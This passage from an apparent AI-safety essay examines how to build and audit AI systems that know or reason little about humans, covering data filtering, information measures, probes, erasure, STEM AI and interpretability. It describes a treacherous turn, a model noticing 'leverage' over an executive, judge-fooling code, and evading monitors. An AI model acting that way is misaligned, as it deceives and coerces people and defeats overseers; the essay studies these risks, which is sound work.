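The evidence from leading models is thinner and less encouraging. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had removed data about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, but had kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar model without the restrictions, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express. Nobody has independently verified the figures. If they are right,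 the model kept most of the ability, perhaps because finding flaws in code mostly requires understanding code well.

O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* in autumn 2026 that he was somewhat worried his paper had given "a too rosy picture" of filtering, since attackers can still retrain a model or put the facts in its prompt. A commenter had objected earlier that a clever enough model could reconstruct the filtered knowledge from general physics and chemistry. The models in these experiments are too weak to test that properly.

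### From virology to people

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can remove precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, such as facts about a virus. They doubt that it can remove general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, because a model can show these without precise knowledge. Earlier experiments with filters for toxic text gave mixed results, and some of the filtered models were easier to trick into misbehaving.

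Some knowledge of people is concentrated in particular documents, and some is spread through almost everything people write. A filter could probably remove the published research on persuasion much as it removes virology, and the model might then be unable to name a single cognitive bias. But people also reveal how they think in novels, product reviews and code comments. Even a paper on steel reflects its writer's guesses about what readers will doubt. A filter that removed all of this would leave hardly any human text to train on.

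Language models seem to learn about minds from general text. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes early experiments in which models passed tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants, without being trained specifically for it. Later results were more convincing, and stronger models now sometimes score above the human average on standard tests.

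Developers currently remove only a narrow range of information about people from training data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers deleted sensitive information that could identify individuals, along with some other personal data. This protects privacy, but a model trained without anyone's home address can still predict human behavior, such as that a tired official will skim a long proposal.

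A system would relearn about people more easily than about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that attackers may struggle to find good data on dangerous biology. They took much of their own material from a collection of documents and test questions that they say cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. Text that reveals how people think is free and almost unlimited. A system would also receive some of this information in use, because every instruction comes from a person. Builders could train a transit planner entirely on invented cities and still have to give it the real city's timetable, where extra trains at half past eight on weekdays and very few at four in the morning reveal when people commute and sleep.

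## Measuring how much a system knows about humans

The definition based on information held measures human-independence in bits, so it can distinguish between a chatbot trained on millions of conversations and a transit planner that has learned commuting hours from a timetable. A pass-or-fail test for human models would put both in the same class.

The standard measure is mutual information. Let *S* be the state of a system, meaning everything stored in its network and memory, and let *F* be some fact about people. Then

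I(*S*; *F*) = H(*F*) − H(*F* | *S*).

H(*F*) is an observer's uncertainty about the fact, in bits, and H(*F* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer sees the system's state. If an official is equally likely to raise any of four objections to a plan, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A system whose state narrows the four to two holds 1 bit of information about the objection. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, a system whose stored answer is right 90% of the time holds about 0.53 bits.

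*Thoughts on Human Models* uses mutual information in two arguments. The one about audits considers mutual information between a system's outputs and the auditing process, while the one about bugs considers it between the system's knowledge and human preferences. The second quantity can be high while the first is low if the system knows a lot about people but none of that knowledge affects its outputs.

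In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah suggested rating human modelling on a scale from 0 to 10, because he thought people who ask only whether a system models humans end up saying too many wrong things. Kumar and Garrabrant had treated it more as a yes-or-no question, arguing that designers should decide early whether to model humans at all, since human models are worth having only if they are very good. That may be sensible advice about what to aim for, but a system designed to have no human models will still fall somewhere on Shah's scale.

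### Facts about physics that also bear on people

In the same conversation, Garrabrant said the best check overseers could hope for might amount to asking whether a network has mutual information with humans. Donald Hobson, who joined the discussion later, objected that this was too low a standard. Garrabrant agreed that mutual information was the wrong measure but thought a workable check would have something in common with it.

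The bar is too low if anything that reduces uncertainty about people counts as a human model. For example, a program that designs bridges has to know the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface. This number reduces uncertainty about people, because gravity affects how high they can jump and how many stairs they will climb, but nobody would want to call it a human model.

Hobson proposed measuring the information that remains after conditioning on physics and other background facts. If *B* stands for the background, the measure becomes

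I(*S*; *F* | *B*) = H(*F* | *B*) − H(*F* | *S*, *B*).

If all the information in the bridge program follows from *B*, an observer who already has *B* learns nothing from the program, so it scores zero.

Hobson did not list the background facts in *B*, and the score depends heavily on them. If *B* contained only the laws of physics, most of psychology would remain uncertain, because, as he pointed out, random quantum events helped to shape it. If *B* included the position of every particle on Earth, there would be almost nothing left to learn about people, and even a system trained on their diaries would score close to zero. Choosing the background facts is harder between these extremes. The builders of a program that designs staircases would probably want to include the length of a human leg, but the builders of a program meant to know nothing about people would not.

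### A secret bit and a random key

Conditioning can also raise a score. Suppose a resident is equally likely to support a new railway (1) or oppose it (0). A clerk tosses a fair coin to get a key, also 1 or 0. The clerk then records 0 if the opinion and the key match, and 1 if they differ.

| Opinion | Key | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. Someone who finds a 1 in the record knows that the resident is either an opponent with key 1 or a supporter with key 0, so the opinion is still a coin toss. The key alone reveals nothing either. But anyone who has both can work out the opinion with certainty:

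I(record; opinion) = 0, I(key; opinion) = 0, I(record, key; opinion) = 1 bit.

Builders could therefore check each dataset separately, find no information about people, and still give the system a complete answer. Under Hobson's measure, the record scores 1 bit if the key is among the background facts and 0 otherwise. The higher score seems right only for a system that can look up the key.

### Why the quantity is hard to compute

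Another participant, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that mutual information requires a probability distribution. If a finished network's parameters and the facts about people are both treated as fixed, there is no uncertainty to reduce and the mutual information is zero. To get a useful answer, an auditor has to imagine many ways people might have been and the system that training would have produced in each case, much as in the alternate-universe test.

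The result depends on how likely the auditor thinks the alternatives were. Suppose a system knows for certain that passengers dislike changing trains. Its knowledge measures 1 bit if the auditor thinks people could as easily have enjoyed changing trains, but 0.08 bits if the auditor thinks there was only a 1% chance of that.

Agreeing on a distribution would not be enough. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can guarantee a large value from a realistic number of samples unless it makes assumptions about the distribution. For a method that gives a minimum value with 99% confidence, that minimum will almost never exceed

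2 ln *N* + 5,

where *N* is the number of samples. The units are nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. A million samples can guarantee at most about 47 bits, and guaranteeing 1,000 bits would take more than 10¹⁴⁹. If each sample is a separate training run, an auditor might manage a thousand, which is enough for 27 bits. McAllester and Stratos also describe an estimator that gives plausible values in practice, but it comes with no guarantee in either direction.

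The theorem limits how confidently an auditor can say that a system knows a lot about humans. Builders who want to demonstrate independence need to show that the system knows very little about them, which seems no easier, because its knowledge could be encrypted.

### An encrypted file

Suppose the planner's disk contains an encrypted survey of residents. The answers contain a million bits of information about the residents, the encryption method is public, and the key is 128 bits long. The file and the key together determine the answers, so someone who has only the file is missing at most 128 bits. By the definition of mutual information, the file holds at least 999,872 bits about the residents.

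An observer with unlimited computing power could try keys until one produced sensible answers. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, so the planner can't use any of the nearly a million bits it holds about people.

In the railway example, the key was as long as the secret, so the record held no information about it. A survey encrypted the same way, with a million-bit random key that the clerk destroyed, would score zero. To anyone without the key, the two files would both look like random noise. An auditor therefore can't certify that a system holds little information about people just because nobody can find any.

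An essay on an alignment forum gives a physical version of the problem. A computer uses a camera to find an object and stores the object's position. Light from the object also hits the computer's case and disturbs its atoms, so the case may hold as much information about the position as the memory does. One commenter accepted that the case has knowledge, but only if it is described atom by atom. Applied to human-independence, this view would mean that every doorknob in a busy building has a detailed human model.

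Garrabrant thought the right concept was "logical mutual information", but admitted that nobody yet knew what that meant. Hobson thought computable approximations to ordinary mutual information would be good enough. Garrabrant replied that this did not specify which approximations to use.

### Usable information

The closest existing concept is probably usable information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by fixing the set of prediction methods that an observer is able to use, which they call V. Each method *f* takes an observation *x* and gives a probability for every possible value of the unknown *y*. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any of these methods can achieve:

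Hᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the minimum, over all *f* in V, of the average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*).

Hᵥ(*Y*) is the same quantity when the observer does not see *x*. The usable information is the difference between them:

Iᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = Hᵥ(*Y*) − Hᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

If V contains every possible method, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If V contains only what a computer can run in a week, the encrypted survey has almost no usable information and the decrypted survey has a million bits. Xu and colleagues point out that decryption therefore violates a rule of the older theory, that processing data can never increase the information it holds about something else. Usable information also depends on direction, since predicting *Y* from *X* can be easy when predicting *X* from *Y* is very hard.

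In the railway example, the amount of usable information depends on the choice of V. An observer limited to linear methods can only multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The opinion depends on whether the record and the key differ, which no choice of weights can capture. Given both the record and the key, the linear observer has 0 bits of usable information about the opinion, while an observer that can compare two digits has 1 bit.

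An auditor would therefore need to choose a V at least as powerful as the system's own methods. With a weaker V, the auditor might find no information in a network even though the network can use it. The right V could also change if the builders later gave the system more computing power. But Xu and colleagues show that usable information can be estimated from samples with a guarantee, provided V is not too complex. Usable information still requires a probability distribution, so it meets only part of Steiner's objection.

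Later work has added versions that would suit an audit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional form, which measures the usable information beyond what another variable provides. With physics as that variable, this would combine Hobson's proposal with a limit on computing power. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a form for single cases, which can be negative when a predictor would have done better without its input. This form could show which residents a planner models accurately and which it gets wrong.

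A related measure concerns what there is to learn from a set of data. AlphaZero trained on no human games, and the rules of chess are short, so on the older theories its network seems to have learned next to nothing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, regard that as clearly wrong. They consider programs *P* that can predict the data *X* within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

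|*P*| + the average of log₂ 1/*P*(*X*).

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to record what it fails to predict. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the data's epiplexity. Random noise has almost none, because a very short program predicts it as well as any longer one. The epiplexity of a log of passengers' journeys would indicate how large a human model a system with limited computing power would benefit from learning from the log. Builders might use this measure to compare datasets before training, although Finzi and colleagues do not discuss this use.

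### Information from the task and from the feedback

A system can acquire information about people from its task or from the feedback it receives in training. Shah began the 2021 conversation by arguing that the task matters most. On this view, a system trained to do physics will learn little about people, while a system that writes advertisements will learn a great deal however its builders train it. Still, every task provides some information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers, especially if they are disguised versions of human problems.

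Garrabrant argued in reply that in amplification, whatever the task, the people who help train the system also oversee it, and that this brings in much of the richness of being human.

Shah restated the point as a difference between two kinds of feedback. Results feedback depends only on whether the answer is good. For example, a simulator might score a planner's network by average journey time. Process feedback depends on how the system reached the answer. An engineer might read the planner's reasoning and mark it down for ignoring a river crossing until late in the design. Shah said that results feedback can be fairly independent of people, but he thought process feedback will necessarily carry a lot of information about them unless there is some correct way to judge reasoning that is independent of humans. The engineer's marks, for instance, show what engineers notice and which explanations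 satisfy them. Near the end of the conversation, Shah said that he had not appreciated this at first and that his original claim had been too strong.

He still thought the size of the effect depends on the task. He guessed that process feedback would multiply the information about people by ten for physics, a number he said he had made up, and add about 1% for sales or marketing. The same amount of feedback could produce both figures. For example, 900 bits of process feedback would raise the total from 100 to 1,000 bits for a physics task that contributes 100 bits, but by only 1% for a marketing task that contributes 90,000.

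Garrabrant accepted that the marketing system's mutual information would barely change, but he felt that process feedback might still bring the system closer to manipulation. If so, the subject of the information matters as well as the amount. The 900 bits from process feedback are about what convinces the system's overseers, and they could be more dangerous than 90,000 bits about what people buy.

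Builders could leave process feedback out of amplification or debate by having human judges or a program score only the results. Shah and Garrabrant agreed that this would defeat most of the purpose of those methods, and Shah compared debate without process feedback to AlphaZero playing against itself.

Garrabrant also described how process feedback might carry little information about people. People may have access to a general method of making decisions that is not specific to humans, but be unable to write it down as code. If they trained a system by following only that method, well-intentioned aliens could train it just as well. He was unsure whether people have such a method. Hobson warned that even people following strict instructions would leak information through side channels. Garrabrant hoped the leaks would stay small enough for long enough to get useful work out of the system.

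### Reading a user's traits from a language model

Researchers have tried to directly measure what a chatbot infers about its user. They mainly use probes, which are simple predictors trained on a network's internal activity. A linear probe's success at predicting a user's age in effect estimates how much information about age linear methods can use.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. They had language models write thousands of conversations while playing users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. On conversations not used in training, the best probes identified the trait 94% to 98% of the time.

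The researchers then changed the chatbot's internal activity to make it treat the user as, for example, richer or poorer, and asked 30 questions for each trait. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and correctly matched them to the kind of user in 93% to 100% of cases. When a user asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

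The probe scores may be high largely because the instructions told the role-playing models to make each conversation reflect the user's trait. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports much weaker results when Kimi K2.6, a far more recent model, had to infer traits from users' conversations. Kimi K2.6 did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. For education it scored 33.0, against 59.7 for that baseline. Linear probes on two other models did better than guessing, but only in some of the later layers.

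A good score can also mean that the user's words give the trait away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well a predictor can do from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is how well it can do from all of it. The informative number is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

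In one experiment, Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies. When the data changed, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data had become less informative, though the network was no worse at using them. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it.

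Garg also compared the results of four well-known probing studies, one of them about users' demographic traits, with a floor calculated from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others. A high probe score alone therefore does not show that a chatbot builds a model of its user. The Hawaii experiment is better evidence because changing the chatbot's internal activity changed its answer. However, a strong enough change might create a distinction that the chatbot would not otherwise draw.

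A high floor is not reassuring for human-independence, because if a user's wording reveals their age, the system has received that information even if it hasn't used it. Systems also seem to act on what they infer about the user. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's beliefs about what kind of person its user was influenced whether it revealed harmful information.

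These experiments cover a few demographic traits, which researchers chose because they could label them. A transit-planning system might have no information about anyone's gender or education and still predict which arguments would persuade an official.

Other models predict human choices by design. Centaur (2025) is a large language model fine-tuned on records of people's decisions in psychology experiments. *VISTA* (2026) describes a method that infers a person's values from a few survey answers and uses them to steer a language model towards that person's judgements. On the Food2D dataset, using the person's answers improved the method's prediction accuracy by 11.4 points, compared with 6.6 for a rival method. Such models could help calibrate a measure of human modelling, since any measure that gave them a low score would clearly be wrong.

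### What erasure removes and what it leaves

If researchers can find information about people in a network, they can try to remove it. Garrabrant compared this to work on fair credit scoring, in which developers check whether a network's last layer reveals an applicant's race and train the network until it doesn't. He wanted a similar but much better method that would apply to a system's thinking about humans.

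Nullspace projection, an early technique, finds the direction in a network's activity that a linear probe uses and removes the activity along that direction. As Garg notes, researchers also use it to test whether a network relies on information that a probe can read. If erasing the information leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, the network probably wasn't using it.

LEACE, a method from 2023, makes the smallest change to the activity that gives every group, such as older and younger users, the same average. After that, provably no linear predictor can identify a user's group better than one that ignores the activity. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the usable information about age is zero when V contains only linear methods.

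In the railway example, suppose a network stores the record and the key side by side. For opponents, the pair is either (0, 0) or (1, 1), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). For supporters, it is either (0, 1) or (1, 0), which also averages (0.5, 0.5). LEACE would change nothing because the averages already match, but the next layer of the network could still recover the resident's opinion exactly by comparing the two digits.

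Later methods also target some nonlinear predictors, but each guarantee covers only a stated set of predictors, and a capable network may be able to compute one outside that set. The network can also infer the erased trait again from the original input, unless the researchers erase it everywhere the input can reach.

Erasure can also remove facts the system needs, because these overlap with facts about people. If builders erased passengers' ages from a transit planner, they might remove some of the information it uses to decide where to put lifts and ramps. They would also need examples labelled with whatever they wanted to erase. Age and gender are easy to label, but nobody has a dataset that labels each item by how much it reveals about human nature.

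## Reasoning that does not concern humans

The reasoning definition restricts what a system reasons about while it works, but allows it to store facts about people. A transit-planning system that stores every passenger's age would meet the definition while it calculated the load on a bridge. It would fail once it started working out which officials would object to the bridge.

Two proposals take this approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" limits how closely an AI may model minds. STEM AI, which Evan Hubinger has assessed, lets an AI consider only science, engineering and mathematics.

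### The behaviorist genie

In Nick Bostrom's terminology, a genie is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, describes a genie that may model minds only with models from an approved class. The name alludes to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour without discussing what went on in the mind.

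A genie that plans transit might, for example, be allowed to treat a crowd as a fluid, or to use a table of how many passengers take the stairs, but not to work out what a particular passenger believes. Yudkowsky wants the restriction to protect against manipulation and mind crime, but he also hopes it will make self-redesign harder and stop the AI from modelling distant, hostile superintelligences. The restriction may therefore cover the genie's own mind and other AI minds as well.

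Such an AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. Yudkowsky therefore counts this restriction among the few that might make an AI safer without making it useless. But its builders would still have to solve most of the other safety problems, including corrigibility. The AI also could not use a deep understanding of people to work out what they meant by an instruction.

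Arbital sketches two ways to build one. In the first, the AI detects when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds, then hands it to the approved models. It would need to do this reliably even for things that people have only partly affected, which includes nearly everything in a city. The second is an AI that cannot improve itself and runs on algorithms its engineers understand. Human monitors approve each new subject before the AI may model it, and they never approve programmer manipulation. The entry warns that such an AI might ask to model a new human subject every second. If each request took a minute to check, 60 monitors would have to be on duty at all times.

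A ban on one subject is hard to enforce because most facts are connected to many others. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, imagines an excellent mathematician that must never know whether 333 is prime. It would have to avoid noticing that the digits add up to 9, which shows 333 is divisible by 9. It would also have a problem if someone asked it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). His other example is an AI that predicts everything in the world except the contents of one basement. He expects many simple ways of enforcing this exclusion to lead the AI to build something that is not technically a model of the basement but does the same job.

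The same could happen with people. A planner that is not allowed to model officials might learn a property of documents that predicts how quickly each one gets through the planning office. It would then have a model of the officials, represented as a property of documents.

Yudkowsky adds that a practical exclusion does not have to be perfect. If the purpose is to prevent manipulation, the planner can have some information about officials, as long as it does not have enough to manipulate them.

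In a comment on the entry, Paul Christiano wrote that he would find it shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and that they would do so only if the world became very well coordinated and every reasonable alternative had failed. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is under control until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it, and that flaw will probably cause harm some other way.

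Scott Garrabrant's later argument about oversight suggests a reply to the second objection. A ban on thinking about people might not repair a faulty system, but it could make the fault easier to notice. This reply works only if overseers can see what the system is thinking about.

### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a STEM AI, a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its overseers use transparency tools, which partly reveal a network's internal workings, to check that it is not thinking about anything outside its sandbox, which here means a range of subjects rather than a sealed computer. This is stricter than the rule for a behaviorist genie, which is allowed to think about people in crude terms, because a STEM AI is not allowed to think about them at all.

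Hubinger assesses each proposal on four criteria, one of which is outer alignment. A proposal meets it if people would like a model that really pursued the training objective. He thinks STEM AI probably fails this criterion because, in the limit, the best problem-solvers would probably seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources, and this would bring them into conflict with people. STEM AI might still be safe overall if overseers could keep such a model from arising in practice, and he thinks the absence of human models could make that significantly easier.

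Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. The hope is that a model that reasons only about its sandbox will not turn against people outside it. But Hubinger points out that such a model could still create other models that reason about the world outside. For example, a system that designs learning algorithms might reason only about algebra, but one of its algorithms could learn about the people whose data it received.

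He sees two possible remedies but is unsure what the right approach is. Overseers could try to keep the model from containing any optimisation process of its own, or they could allow such processes but require them to be myopic, meaning that they choose outputs by a fixed standard regardless of the consequences.

A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. Hubinger thought this would depend on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with fields such as language, and he noted existing progress in theorem proving and protein folding. Rohin Shah was more doubtful in 2021. He cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as proof that a system can sometimes do good science without human models, but he bet against training a system to reason well about science in general this way. He expected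 that learning how to reason from people would be much easier than discovering it through something like evolution. Developers have mostly trained systems to learn from people.

The last criterion, performance competitiveness, is whether the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI. Hubinger calls this perhaps one of the biggest sticking points, because the sandbox excludes so many jobs. But cures for major illnesses or advances in nanotechnology could be worth more than anything that other forms of advanced AI produce.

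STEM AI is also the only one of the eleven proposals that cannot help with alignment research, because its safety depends on its not thinking about people, including how to align AI systems with them. Hubinger worries that it could give the world powerful technology for building other AI systems without making those systems more likely to be safe. Its operators might reduce this risk by directing it towards technologies that could help with alignment, such as the emulation of whole human brains, though he is quite unsure how well that would work.

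One commenter on the overview conjectured that valuable science requires a human perspective, so a STEM AI would either model people or be bad at science. AlphaFold is a counterexample, but people had already posed the problem it worked on. The conjecture is more plausible for a system that has to decide which problems are worth solving.

### Seat measurements and puzzle answers

Neither proposal includes a test for whether a thought concerns people. Two invented cases show why such a test is hard to write.

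Suppose a program designs seats for a train. Its instructions specify a seat height of 43 centimetres and a maximum sideways acceleration of one metre per second squared. The seat height comes from measurements of people's legs, while the acceleration limit comes from passengers' own judgements of what they could tolerate. The program uses both as plain numbers, just as it uses the strength of steel. This seems acceptable under the reasoning definition, even though the numbers contain information about people. It stops being acceptable if the program starts working out whether passengers would put up with a rougher ride to shorten the trip.

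A behaviorist genie would have to be more careful. People have affected both numbers, so its detector should respond to them. The genie could then pass the problem to an approved model, such as a jointed dummy of fixed size, and continue. A STEM AI has no approved models of people, so its overseers would have to decide in advance whether a seat belongs in the sandbox.

In the other case, a program is solving a geometry puzzle. A rough calculation puts the missing length between 12.9 and 13.2, and the program answers 13 because puzzle answers are nearly always whole numbers. This pattern exists because puzzle authors like tidy answers, but nothing in the program's working needs to refer to an author, so an overseer would see only a rule about numbers.

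This rule is harmless, but a program could learn similar rules about which kinds of proof a human marker tends to accept without checking. It would be hard to tell the two apart by monitoring, since both would look like facts about mathematics. Changing the puzzles and the marking would be simpler. If a program generated the puzzles with random lengths, guessing whole numbers would no longer help, and if a proof checker did the marking, there would be no human marker to learn about.

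### Reasoning about agents in general

Decision theory studies how agents of any kind should choose. In the discussion after Shah and Garrabrant's 2021 conversation, one participant asked whether a STEM AI should be allowed to think about decision theory. He suggested that AI safety research requires little more than decision theory, so a system that could think about agents might solve the whole problem. That would answer Hubinger's objection that STEM AI cannot help with alignment. But he also saw a danger that such a system might attack its operators without knowing they were human.

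A system could represent its situation as a game against an unknown player who can end the game at any time. It might work out that it should seem cooperative until the other player can no longer stop it. This reasoning uses no facts about human psychology.

In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well until it can act against its operators. Shah thought that if overseers want to exclude all reasoning that could help a system plan one, they probably need to exclude general reasoning about agents too. Garrabrant found general reasoning about agents less frightening than thinking about humans, but still worth worrying about.

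He was also concerned that powerful problem-solving might require thinking about agents. He had imagined a universe whose physics gives unlimited computing power to anyone who reverses one particular hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute but extremely hard to undo. The example was meant to show that a system could in principle be very useful without knowing anything about people. Reversing the hash is a purely mathematical task, but a system might still be unable to do it without thinking about agents.

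A system working on a very hard problem has to manage its own effort, deciding which approach to try and when to give up, much as an agent does. Garrabrant thought a system might direct its effort without representing itself as an agent, and that this might be enough. But he was confused about what the parts of agency are, and unsure which of them a capable system would inevitably develop. He said that if such a system needs the dangerous parts, many plans are doomed.

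A strict ban on reasoning about agents would also exclude some of the best examples of human-independent training. A program that learns Go or chess by self-play chooses its moves by considering how an opponent who wants to win would reply. Overseers could make an exception for opponents inside a game, but they would then have to distinguish reasoning about those opponents from reasoning about the program's operators, which is harder than checking for any reasoning about agents.

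### Ignorance and ability

Shah thought the STEM approach was less risky than amplification for systems somewhat more capable than people. He was far more afraid of it for arbitrarily capable systems, because he expected that pursuing resources would give such systems a motive to study people. With amplification, he said, developers can at least hope they have trained the system to really try to do what they want, whereas a STEM AI that discovered people would have had no such training.

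The objection is strongest against a system that can observe or act on the outside world. Even a system with a motive to study people needs information about them to do so. A theorem prover sealed off in the way davidad proposes would have very little, while a system that runs factories or orders its own experiments would have much more.

Garrabrant meant such systems to be temporary and agreed that the plan postpones the problem, since human values must eventually shape the future. The plan depends on whether the system can do something decisive before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous. One use he mentioned was to develop brain scanning and enormous computers, then run simulated people who would answer hard questions by consulting one another. He offered this as a proof of concept and called one version, which turned Jupiter into a computer, silly.

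Neither Shah nor Garrabrant could say whether the safe range of ability extends far enough. Garrabrant conceded that his example might need a system far beyond human ability, which is the kind Shah feared most. Shah judged amplification more than a hundred times as likely to work as the STEM approach, taking into account the whole plan for using the system. Garrabrant wanted researchers to study the STEM approach because he was dissatisfied with every option, but he did not claim that it was likely to succeed.

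### Reading the subject of a model's reasoning

Both proposals depend on overseers being able to tell what a system is thinking about. Recent interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, has made some progress. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a way to read unspoken concepts from the company's Claude models.

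Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for internal activity that would make a model more likely to say a given word at some later point. Let *h* be the activity at one layer of the network. The researchers measure how a small change in *h* affects the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J*. Another matrix, *W*, converts the final layer's activity into a score for each item in the model's vocabulary. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the scores are

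*W* × *J* × *h*.

The highest-scoring words suggest which concepts are active at that layer. When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this with 50 two-step questions, replacing the unstated concept with a random one of the same type. The model's top answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

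Like the Hawaii experiment, this tests both whether a model has a concept and whether it uses it. The lens can also detect subjects that would matter to the overseers of a STEM AI. When a model received a protein's raw sequence, the readout showed the protein's biological function. When Sonnet 4.5 received emails revealing an executive's affair in a test, "leverage" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything. An overseer could reasonably treat protein function as a subject within the AI's sandbox and leverage as one outside it.

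But the lens misses some reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue passages with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its lines at about the right place, which requires some record of their length, but almost no numbers appeared in the readout. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the line length directly, the numbers appeared and the same replacement changed the answer.

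A model can therefore do a well-practised calculation without its subject appearing in the lens's output. If training made a model very good at pleasing readers, it might adjust its wording to suit them without the lens ever showing "reader". The concepts that the lens finds account for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's activity, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through them. A capable system might also learn to keep forbidden subjects out of whatever its overseers monitor.

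The readout can also contain concepts that the model isn't using for its task. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about as often when a model continued a Spanish passage as when it had to name the language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the language the model named, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. A planner's readout might likewise contain "passenger" even if the planner made no use of the concept. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that telling Claude not to think about something made the concept more active than never mentioning it. An instruction to ignore people might therefore make concepts of people appear in the readout.

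Anthropic's researchers developed the lens on the company's own models, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on an open model. The lens would be harder to use on a STEM AI because it can label a concept only with a word from the model's vocabulary, and in its basic form only with a single word or word fragment. A system trained purely on abstract problems might have no word for "inspector", so if it formed a model of an inspector, the lens would have no label for it. The lens works best on models that have learned from human text, which are also the models that know the most about people.

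## Which conception serves which purpose

Even if overseers could read all of a system's thoughts, they would still have to decide which ones to forbid, and that depends on the hazard they want to avoid. The table below shows how well each of the five definitions of human-independence serves each of the six purposes. Its verdicts are reconstructed from the arguments in *Thoughts on Human Models* and the debates that followed it, on the assumption that the system has enough computing power to do useful work under each definition.

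| Purpose | Physics-only | Convergence | Alternate-universe test | Information held | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | No | No | Mostly | Yes, if it counts knowledge of the auditor | Partly |
| Distance from manipulation | No | No | Mostly | Partly | Yes, if overseers can check it |
| Harmless failure when there are bugs | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fewer targets for threats | Indirectly | No | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |
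| No mistreatment of simulated minds | No | No | For human minds only | No | Yes, if it covers every mind |
| No unexpected agents | No | No | No | No | No |

For an audit to be independent, the system must be ignorant of the auditor's judgement, but it can know almost everything else. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the audit to an exam. Marks are a fairly good measure of how well students know a subject if they studied the subject itself, but a worse one the more they practised on past papers instead. A transit-planning system could likewise study every journey in the city, as long as it didn't study what earlier panels had approved. Paul Christiano's idea of hiding facts about people from a question-answering system had much the same aim (*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, 2021).

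The reasoning definition is only partly useful for audits, because training can favour outputs that please an auditor even if the system never reasons about one. Wen and colleagues rewarded a language model for passing simple tests, and it learned to write faulty programs that human judges accepted. The model may have had no representation of a judge.

One commenter on the essay suggested testing how much this matters by training a system on a deliberately distorted version of human approval, then checking whether its designs avoid what people would actually disapprove of. If they do, the system can cope with some distortion in what it learns. However, builders have to invent the distortion, and it may be quite different from the real gap between what people approve of and what they want.

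The reasoning definition offers no protection against bugs, since a bug can disable the rule itself. Protection against threats depends on the system's goals, which none of the definitions restricts directly. Several entries say "indirectly" because a system that has no information about human welfare can hardly have it as a goal. Shah objected that he would rather have an aligned system that can be a target for threats than an unaligned system where threats don't hurt people. His objection is weaker for a protein-design program, because nobody needs such a program to care about people.

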